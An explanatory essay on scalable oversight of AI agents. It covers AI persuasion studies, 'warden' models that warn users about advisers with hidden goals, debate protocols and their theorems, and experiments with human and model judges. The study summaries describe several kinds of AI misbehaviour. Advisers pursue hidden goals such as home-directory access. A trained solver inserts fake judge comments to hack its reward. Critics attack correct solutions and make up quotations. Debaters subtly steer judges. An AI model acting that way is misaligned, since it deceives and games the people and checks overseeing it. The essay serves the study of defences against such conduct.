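Current models are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers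 by 5.9 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

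Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting a false claim past a careful reviewer. The policy questions had no agreed answer, so a participant who changed their mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Nobody asked the participants to look for errors or rewarded them for finding any. The payment reviewer can run the code, and a persuasive summary from the agent won't change the test result. The effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that wouldn't help a reviewer whose approval takes effect immediately.

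A more worrying finding for oversight is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A reviewer who skims a long explanation late in the day may likewise miss inaccurate claims and be persuaded by them. A company could try limiting the length of its agent's explanations, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether this helps people find errors.

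### A second model that warns people

People resist manipulation better when another AI warns them about it. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser. They chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment, and decided which files a coding agent could access. In two of the decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as gaining access to the user's entire home directory.

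Some participants also had a *warden*, a second model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. It couldn't see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages. Advisers with hidden goals achieved them in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The drop was 39 percentage points for file access but 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

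The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by an average of 8.6 points. Some of that caution was harmless or even useful. For example, when an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder, warned users typically offered to upload the specific files instead.

The warden was a weaker model than the adviser. In a larger set of simulations that replaced the users with language models, advisers with hidden goals succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. So a weaker model can sometimes give useful warnings about a more capable one.

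This is good evidence that people can be harder to mislead than persuasion experiments suggest. But the researchers told the adviser to pursue its hidden goal, and its manipulation took place in a conversation that the warden could read. A refund bug that survived selection might leave no trace in anything the agent wrote to the reviewer. The researchers also hadn't trained the adviser to get past the warden. If developers rewarded an agent for conversations in which the warden stayed silent, they would select for manipulation that the warden doesn't recognise. The study also doesn't show how much of the effect came from what the warnings said and how much from the warden's mere presence.

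### Checks that selection has not weakened

Developers can avoid much of the problem by rewarding correctness instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for right answers or for programs that passed every available test, correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after training on approval. Evaluators' confidence in their judgments of programs also became a better guide to whether those judgments were right.

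This requires a check that covers everything that matters, and nobody has one for the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. An agent can exploit gaps in a test just as it can exploit a rater's blind spots.

Another remedy is to have someone whose ratings weren't used in training judge the outputs. In the worked example, suppose a second reviewer also passes 95% of correct outputs but only 20% of the wrong ones that survived selection, regardless of what the first reviewer decided. About 95% of the outputs that both approve are then correct. If she instead passes 90% of those wrong outputs, as the first reviewer does, only about 82% of the outputs that both approve are correct.

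The second reviewer therefore needs different blind spots from the first, and choosing a different person does not guarantee that. Wen's evaluators were new judges too, since none of their verdicts went into training. The programming model had trained on two simple tests per problem, but its wrong programs still passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves. The company must also keep the second reviewer's verdicts out of later training, or the agent may learn to make mistakes that she misses as well.

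A judge can also work out an answer before seeing the agent's. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, this method stopped best-of-N selection from exploiting the AI judge on a coding task, but it made the results worse on a task the judge couldn't solve. The method is therefore least useful for work beyond the judge's ability.

A company can audit how far selection has gone by giving the agent tasks with known answers, collecting its wrong outputs and measuring how many the reviewers approve. The audit should use the agent's own mistakes, because reviewers might approve 90% of those but only 20% of ordinary bugs planted by testers. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap in a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but did little better than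 chance on errors produced by RLHF.

Experts often struggle to spot even planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. Given a wrong rating and a correct one, an expert would agree less with the wrong one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

When tasks have no known answers, the company can have experts examine a random sample of approved outputs at length. In the worked example, about 5% of approved outputs are wrong before selection and 19% afterwards. If a day is enough to recognise a bad change, an expert who spent a day on each of 50 approved changes would expect to find two or three bad ones before selection and nine or ten afterwards.

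*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends such random reviews for medical AI, including reviews of cases an AI judge hasn't flagged. It also advises sampling cases where the judge and a clinician agree, since both may have made the same mistake. Auditors shouldn't see the earlier verdict before reaching their own. The paper cites a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

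## Dividing a judgement so that a person checks a small part of it

An expert who spends a day on each sampled change can tell a company how often its reviewers approve bad ones, but only if she can judge a whole change. If nobody can do that in a day, or at all, the company could split the judgement into parts small enough for a person to check, and have AI systems do much of the splitting.

### Three ways to split a judgement

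*Iterated amplification* starts with a person who can't answer a question but can break it into easier ones. To decide whether the payment change is safe, she might ask whether it stops the double charges, whether it affects refunds and whether it exposes customer records. An AI answers these questions and she combines the answers. Developers then train the AI on the result, so it can answer the original question directly and help with harder ones.

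*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies a similar idea to ratings. Developers train AI systems on tasks that people can rate, then use those systems to help people rate harder work. One system might test the payment change while another traces where the money goes.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) instead proposed a contest in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's gain is the other's loss, each does best by exposing the other's mistakes.

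*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to factored cognition, in which a person divides a task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Both end in pieces that a person can handle. Under amplification, the reviewer has to think of the right question, and one who has never heard of equal refunds may not ask about them, whereas in a debate the opposing system can win by raising them. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate, though they note that developers could also train an AI to ask the subquestions in amplification.

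### A debate about the payment change

Suppose the agent that wrote the 400 lines, the proposer, must defend them before a judge. A second system, the critic, earns a reward if it defeats the proposer.

The proposer claims that the change stops the double charges and breaks nothing else. The critic replies that if the company sends a customer two equal refunds within a minute, the new rule will block the second. The dispute is now about one rule instead of 400 lines. The proposer answers that the rule never applies to refunds, because a software library handles them separately, and cites the library's documentation. The critic accepts the documentation but says it describes version 5, while the payment system runs version 4, which treats refunds like charges. The proposer insists that the system runs version 5. The judge opens the configuration file on the live server and reads the version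 number.

The last step follows an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), where a dispute about a large code change also comes down to a library version.

The judge has decided the debate without reading the change, relying on each side to contest any step it could have won. If the file lists version 4, she has learned of a real flaw. If it lists version 5, she knows only that this objection failed and must assume the critic had no better one. A critic that didn't know about the equal refunds would not have started this argument.

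### Why an honest debater could win

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they illustrate with the example of counting prime numbers.

There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose the proposer says there are 26. It must then say how many are below 50 and how many are from 50 to 99, and the two counts must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of the proposer's counts is wrong. The critic points to a half with a wrong count, and the proposer splits that half. They repeat this, and after about seven splits the proposer is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and the critic wins. For primes below a billion, the same debate takes about 30 splits, and the judge only has to check the sums and test one number.

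A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible arguments. In symbols, the proposer can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict, where 1 means that the proposer wins. The proposer needs an opening statement after which it can answer every possible reply from the critic and still be able to win.

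Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a fast algorithm and let the number of statements grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play, the judge can then settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who just checks one proposed answer can settle only questions in NP, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

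They call this an analogy, and it makes strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge makes no mistakes. The judge must also have access to the facts in dispute, since a debate about how a coin landed is no use if the judge never sees the coin. Real training may not reach perfect play. For example, two systems might learn to be honest, lose the ability to spot lies because they no longer meet any, and then start lying again.

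### Debaters with limited computing power

The critic in the prime example has to know which half contains the wrong count, and finding out could take far more computation than making the false claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

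In a simple version, the proposer writes out every step of its work, the critic points out one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol also allows *cross-examination*, in which the participants question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. The number of human judgements stays below a fixed limit, however long the work is.

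This works only if the proposer can write an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. For the payment change, the proposer would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A capable agent may be unable to do this for a judgement it didn't reach through such an argument.

A fixed limit can also be very high. In the version for human judgements that vary, a number K measures how strongly small shifts in those judgements can affect the final answer. When the critic disputes a step that depends on human judgement, the protocol collects

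192d² log 100 answers, where d = 150K rounded up.

Even with K = 1, that is nearly 20 million human answers to one question. The theorem is about how the number grows, so a practical version would have to use far fewer.

### How many bits the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's reading directly. Take a yes-or-no question f about an input of n bits. Its *Debate Query Complexity*, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a judge must be allowed to inspect, from the input and the debate transcript together, so that an honest debater can always secure the right verdict. Their main theorem is

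PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The class PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an extra string of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length n but not on its contents. By the theorem, debate can settle exactly the questions in this class when the judge reads at most a constant times log n bits.

For a numerical example, suppose a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates (2²⁰) computes the answer. The paper proves that

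DQC(f) ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3 = 20 + 3 = 23.

The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output it says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, one bit for its claimed output, and two bits for its inputs. An AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 should output 0, so the proposer loses if it wrote 1.

The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That overstates the theorem, because O(log n) allows any constant multiple of log n. About 20 queries is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. If the circuit for such an input had n² gates, the bound above would still be only about 43 queries.

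But a count of bits doesn't measure human effort. A person can apply the rule for an AND gate in a second, but might need a week to answer "Does this function treat customers fairly?", even though that answer also fits in one bit. The theorem assumes that everyone already has an exact circuit for the question, and nobody has one for "Is this payment change good?". The transcript can also be very long. In the example, the proposer writes more than a million gate values, and the judge can ignore nearly all of them only because the critic has checked them. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it leaves open how human value judgements would affect the count.

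### Flaws that neither side can find

When people tried debate, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The early theory had missed this problem, which Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020).

Suppose the proposer supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims. The critic has good reason to think the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one subclaim is wrong, but it can't tell which. If only one is false and the critic picks at random, it has a 1% chance of finding it. If the false subclaim rests on another 100, and the false one of those on 100 more, the chance of reaching the error falls to one in a million, and the judge sees the critic keep attacking sound steps.

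The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument the critic calls flawed, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any correct argument that was long enough. *Debate Update* offered no fix and warned that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

The payment critic can avoid obfuscation by demonstrating the refund flaw in a test, because then nobody needs to find the faulty step in the proposer's argument. It is most dangerous for claims that no test can settle in time.

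### What prover-estimator debate repairs

The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shifts the job of finding a mistake to the *prover*. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim.

If neither side can find the error in a false argument, the estimator can give low probabilities to the subclaims, and the prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The estimator therefore wins on average, and it needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

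An honest prover can also lose this way. Suppose its conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. If the estimator gives each a probability of 99% and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover would have to show that a particular subclaim should have been given 100% instead of 99%. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. For the payment change, the prover could use overlapping tests, so that the case for the code holds even if a few of them are weak.

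Without stability, false arguments still lose on average, but some true ones lose too. Rejecting a true argument is usually a better mistake for an overseer than accepting a false one, because the overseer can ask for another version. But a long proof in which every step must hold is unstable in this sense. Lean checks such proofs well if someone can write them formally.

Even a formal guarantee of oversight needs checking. The original version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision includes the corrected definition.

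### A protocol that limits how fragile an argument can be

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen went further in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). In their protocol, the proposer splits a claim into subclaims and marks each true or false. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, according to calculated probabilities, and the debate continues there.

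Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the true number is below 50, at least 17 of those 66 entries are false, so a critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the proposer claims only 50 supporting papers, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick has a one in 50 chance of finding it.

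The paper measures this fragility with a number ρ, called *fractional block sensitivity*. It is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If a debate passes through d levels of subclaims, and ρ is the highest fragility the rules allow, then

P(a false claim loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Running the debate 300 times would expose it with about 99% probability and require at most 300 human judgements. With 99 branches at each level, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would require 970,299 judgements.

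Prover-estimator debate protects against false claims only on average, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does. Under the new protocol, each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other side does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but not how they reach them. Under any such protocol, the number of judgements has to grow in proportion to ρᵈ, which is large for fragile arguments. For ρ = 50 and three levels, ρᵈ is 125,000.

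The guarantee also depends on the rule for combining the subclaims. If all 66 papers support the assumption but share the same mistaken method, the proposer can win honestly and still be wrong.

### Accurate arguments that steer the judge

A debater can win with a correct conclusion and still influence what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do this with accurate evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though nobody asked it to judge the cause. Similarly, the payment agent could show that its change is safe while choosing true facts that make the company's engineers look careless. The company might then give the agent more access.

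Holland and colleagues analyse the version of the 2023 protocol in which the proposer reports a probability at each step and the critic objects if the report is too far off. The proposer can shift its reports slightly, in a direction that depends on some hidden fact. Shifts too small for the critic to challenge barely affect the proposer's chance of winning, but over many steps they can reveal a lot about that fact to anyone who has the transcript.

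Their theorems measure the information in the transcript, which shows an opportunity for influence but not whether a judge would notice the information or believe it. As a partial remedy, the critic can also object to a steady bias across a window of recent steps. With a window of 100 steps, the critic can detect a bias about a tenth as large as it could by checking one step. This makes more work for the judge, and it wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which true facts to mention about the engineers.

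### When experts still disagree about the last step

The debate about the payment change ended with a version number that anyone could read. Many other debates would end with a question that informed people disagree about, because narrowing a question doesn't always make it factual.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods, and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If the critic objects, raters consider the question, and the proposer wins if close to three-quarters agree. The debate establishes how people would answer, but not whether the study is flawed.

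Splitting the question further wouldn't tell the payment company's managers how many double charges are worth one lost refund. Experts can also disagree about how to weigh evidence, as when three studies contradict ten weaker ones. Irving and colleagues warn that debate follows one line of evidence, whereas many judgements depend on combining several. A debater can summarise all the evidence and let its opponent attack the summary, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether this works in general.

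Several judges can also make the same mistake, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that most of the voters share. The 2023 paper leaves open whether its guarantees can still hold when a judge answers some of the questions wrongly.

Irving and colleagues would therefore have judges reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows why the question can't be settled. The answer "nobody can tell whether this is safe" is useful to the payment company, which can then refuse the change or limit what the code can do. But if judges accept that answer too easily, debaters could give it to every hard question.

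### What justifies trust in the helper

All these methods use an AI to help judge an AI. If the overseer needs another AI to check the helper, she also needs a reason to trust that one, and so on.

When the critic finds a flaw, the judge doesn't need to trust it much, because she can check details such as the library version it names. She depends on the critic much more when it finds nothing. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman hoped that every answer people rely on could be traced back to something a human fully understood, with the model serving only as a tool for getting there. Debate aims for this during training, when people judge at least some of the disputes. But once the system is deployed, the 2023 proposal uses no human feedback, and the company accepts the proposer's output unless the critic objects.

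Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters, so that neither can tell lies that the other is too weak to refute. But both sides then have the same gaps in knowledge, which makes them more likely to make the same errors. If the network never learned that the company sends equal refunds, neither side will mention them.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replace the two debaters with a single AI that proves its answer to the judge, so their protocols don't depend on an opponent's willingness to object. According to Li, Xun and colleagues, these protocols require either that the result stay the same when a small share of the human judgements is wrong, or that those judgements follow a special algebraic pattern. The computation must also be fixed in advance.

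**Narrow assistants.** Transluce, a research organisation founded by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, trains assistants for particular oversight tasks. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes a tool called Docent, which turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, into a detailed rubric for recognising it in agents' transcripts. Experts can read and correct the rubric. Transluce also trains "investigator agents" to find situations that make a model misbehave. One found a prompt that led a model to encourage a distressed user to harm themselves, and a person can confirm this by reading the exchange.

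AI assistants could help people oversee an agent because many oversight tasks are hard to do but easy to check. For example, developers can plant a bug, see whether the assistant finds it, and repeat this thousands of times. The assistant may not need to match the agent's general ability. Transluce built a specialised model from a small open model to describe what makes individual neurons in a network respond, and it did this better than the much larger GPT-4.

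As in tests of human reviewers, planted bugs here cover only flaws that someone thought of. Schwettmann also notes that finding a situation that triggers bad behaviour doesn't show how likely that situation is in real use. If another language model marks the assistant's work during training, the assistant can learn to repeat the marker's mistakes.

**Chains of small steps.** People could check one model themselves, use it to check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Each checker then faces only a small gap in ability. But mistakes can accumulate. If the checker at each of ten steps has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a model, and nothing later corrects the mistake, the chance that all ten steps go right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

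Later models might catch some earlier mistakes, but this is less likely if each model learned from its predecessor's verdicts, because it may have learned to miss the same mistakes. Ten approvals in a row could then be little more evidence than one. A model may also be only slightly better than its checker at most tasks but far better at some, such as hiding flaws in code.

Adding AI checkers helps less when they miss the same flaws. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, only one bad change in a thousand gets past all three. If instead half of each checker's misses are flaws that all related models overlook, at least 5% of bad changes get past all three, about fifty times as many. Adding more checkers of the same kind can't bring the figure below 5%.

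Using models from different companies may help, but they have often learned from much of the same text, and sometimes from each other's outputs. The payment company can measure the overlap in their mistakes by testing several checkers on the same known flaws and counting how many they all miss. It can also add checks that don't rely on a language model's judgement, such as a test with two equal refunds or a comparison with the bank's records, which would show a missing refund even if every model had overlooked it.

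## Experiments with judges who get help from an AI

The payment company can count the flaws its AI checkers miss because it knows which ones it planted. A test of whether people can oversee an AI more capable than they are likewise needs someone who knows the right answers and a judge who doesn't.

### Ways to put a judge at a disadvantage

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*, in which the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the AI's help to try a task they couldn't do alone, and the experts then check the result. The payment company could ask accountants who don't program to judge 50 code changes with an AI's help, and then have its best engineers spend a day checking each change. The help worked if the accountants' verdicts came close to the engineers'.

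Bowman and colleagues ran a simple experiment of this kind in 2022. People answered hard exam questions, and questions about long texts, while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did better than either they or the model did alone.

Sandwiching tests whether help can make up for missing expertise, but it can't show what happens once the AI is more capable than the experts too, because then nobody can mark the answers. An assistant that makes honest mistakes is also easier to work with than one that hides its mistakes on purpose.

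Other experiments hide information from the judge. For example, the judge may have to answer questions about a story that only the two debaters can read. This tests whether a debate brings out evidence that the judge lacks. It is less relevant to the payment reviewer, who can open all 400 lines of code but has trouble understanding them. Debaters can also settle many disputes about a story by quoting it, but no text states what the new code will do next month.

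Researchers can also use a weaker model as the judge. It can give thousands of verdicts cheaply, so researchers can study what happens when an AI is trained to win the judge's approval. But a weaker model has often learned from much of the same text as the stronger one, and it may make different mistakes than a person would.

All of these designs need questions with known answers, so they can't directly test oversight of the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

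Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 Michael and colleagues tested debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't. They found that debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

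### People who read a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test in which people who knew little about the subject judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft, and each paired a true statement with a false one.

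One pair of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable. Participants picked a statement, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of debate and picked again. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other debater insisted that there was no working supersonic airliner to ban. Participants were told not to look anything up, so they had to rely on the debaters to learn whether Concorde had flown.

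The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, but its main result comes from the 92 people who judged a debate. Before the debate, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned a single adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Sixteen switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

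A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still far from reliable, since guessing would give 50%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the final figure alone doesn't rule out guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Better evidence for debate is that many more people switched towards the truth than away from it.

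Carro and colleagues also recorded what people believed about each topic in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal. Among those who began with the right general belief, debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 61.7% to 70.2%. Among those who began with the wrong one, debate raised it from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement.

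Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Combining several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In another condition, people discussed the debate in a chat room, which left accuracy at about 62% and raised confidence from 66 to 71.

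Confidence was still a useful signal. When people were at least 85% confident in their judgement after a debate, they were right 75% of the time. But people were that confident in only 27.6% of their judgements. A company that relied only on these judgements would have no verdict in most cases, and a quarter of the verdicts it did have would be wrong.

### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models weaker than the debaters. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement.

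| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help Claude Sonnet 4 either, since its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

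All the models except Gemma scored far higher than the people. On these questions, an overseer who skipped the debate and asked GPT-4o would have been right much more often than one who read the debate and decided alone. As the researchers point out, the facts were probably in the models' training data, so most of the models had little to gain from the debate. People overseeing a very capable agent can't count on having a weaker model that already knows the answer.

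The researchers told some models to start from a false belief, so that the judges would have more to learn, and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models may have had trouble following both instructions, so these results are weak evidence about how anyone corrects a real mistake.

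Panels of identical judges tended to follow the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Seven judges drawn from different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

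### When a critic has something to add

Debate helped weaker models more consistently in a May 2026 experiment where no model had to defend a claim it had judged false. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

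The tasks were 976 problems from programming contests and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see both the problem and the solution. To measure how well it judged, the researchers used a score called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For correct solutions, P is the share of approved solutions that were correct, and R is the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. The researchers calculated a second F1 for incorrect solutions in the same way and averaged the two. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct and a judge approves everything. The judge is right 80% of the time, but the F1 is 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, for an average of 0.44. This difference matters because judges who hear only from the proposer tend to agree with it.

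With the main prompts, the critic raised the average score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. One of the judges that improved, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. A judge can therefore benefit from criticism of work it couldn't have produced, at least when it can test the criticism, for example by running the code on an input the critic names.

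Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held for the two pairs that didn't improve. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the payment company could check for both conditions before relying on a critic. It could show the critic and the judge the same changes with known flaws, and see whether the judge runs the tests the critic proposes.

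Rebuttals added nothing measurable. A single independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate at a lower cost.

### Training an AI against its judge

The debaters in these experiments had no chance to learn what persuades a particular judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gave debaters that chance. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the ratings that people provide in RLHF.

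The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, called the solver below, on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right and stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly behind the judge and soon overtook it.

In the baseline the solver earned reward by convincing the judge. In debate training a copy of the same model acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If r was the share of votes in the solver's favour, then

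solver's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r

before any penalties for length or format. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all of them did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

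With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the known answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

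However, the critic was still dishonest. It learned to attack nearly all correct solutions, even when its instructions told it to confirm them, sometimes by quibbling over the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

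In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. When the solver was allowed to answer the critique, its accuracy returned almost to the level it reached with the stronger judge.

Even a critic that knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge of it. The researchers trained one version of the critic using the correct answers and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not the solution was correct. It improved slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions well. This result gives little support to Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since this judge was hard to convince of the truth.

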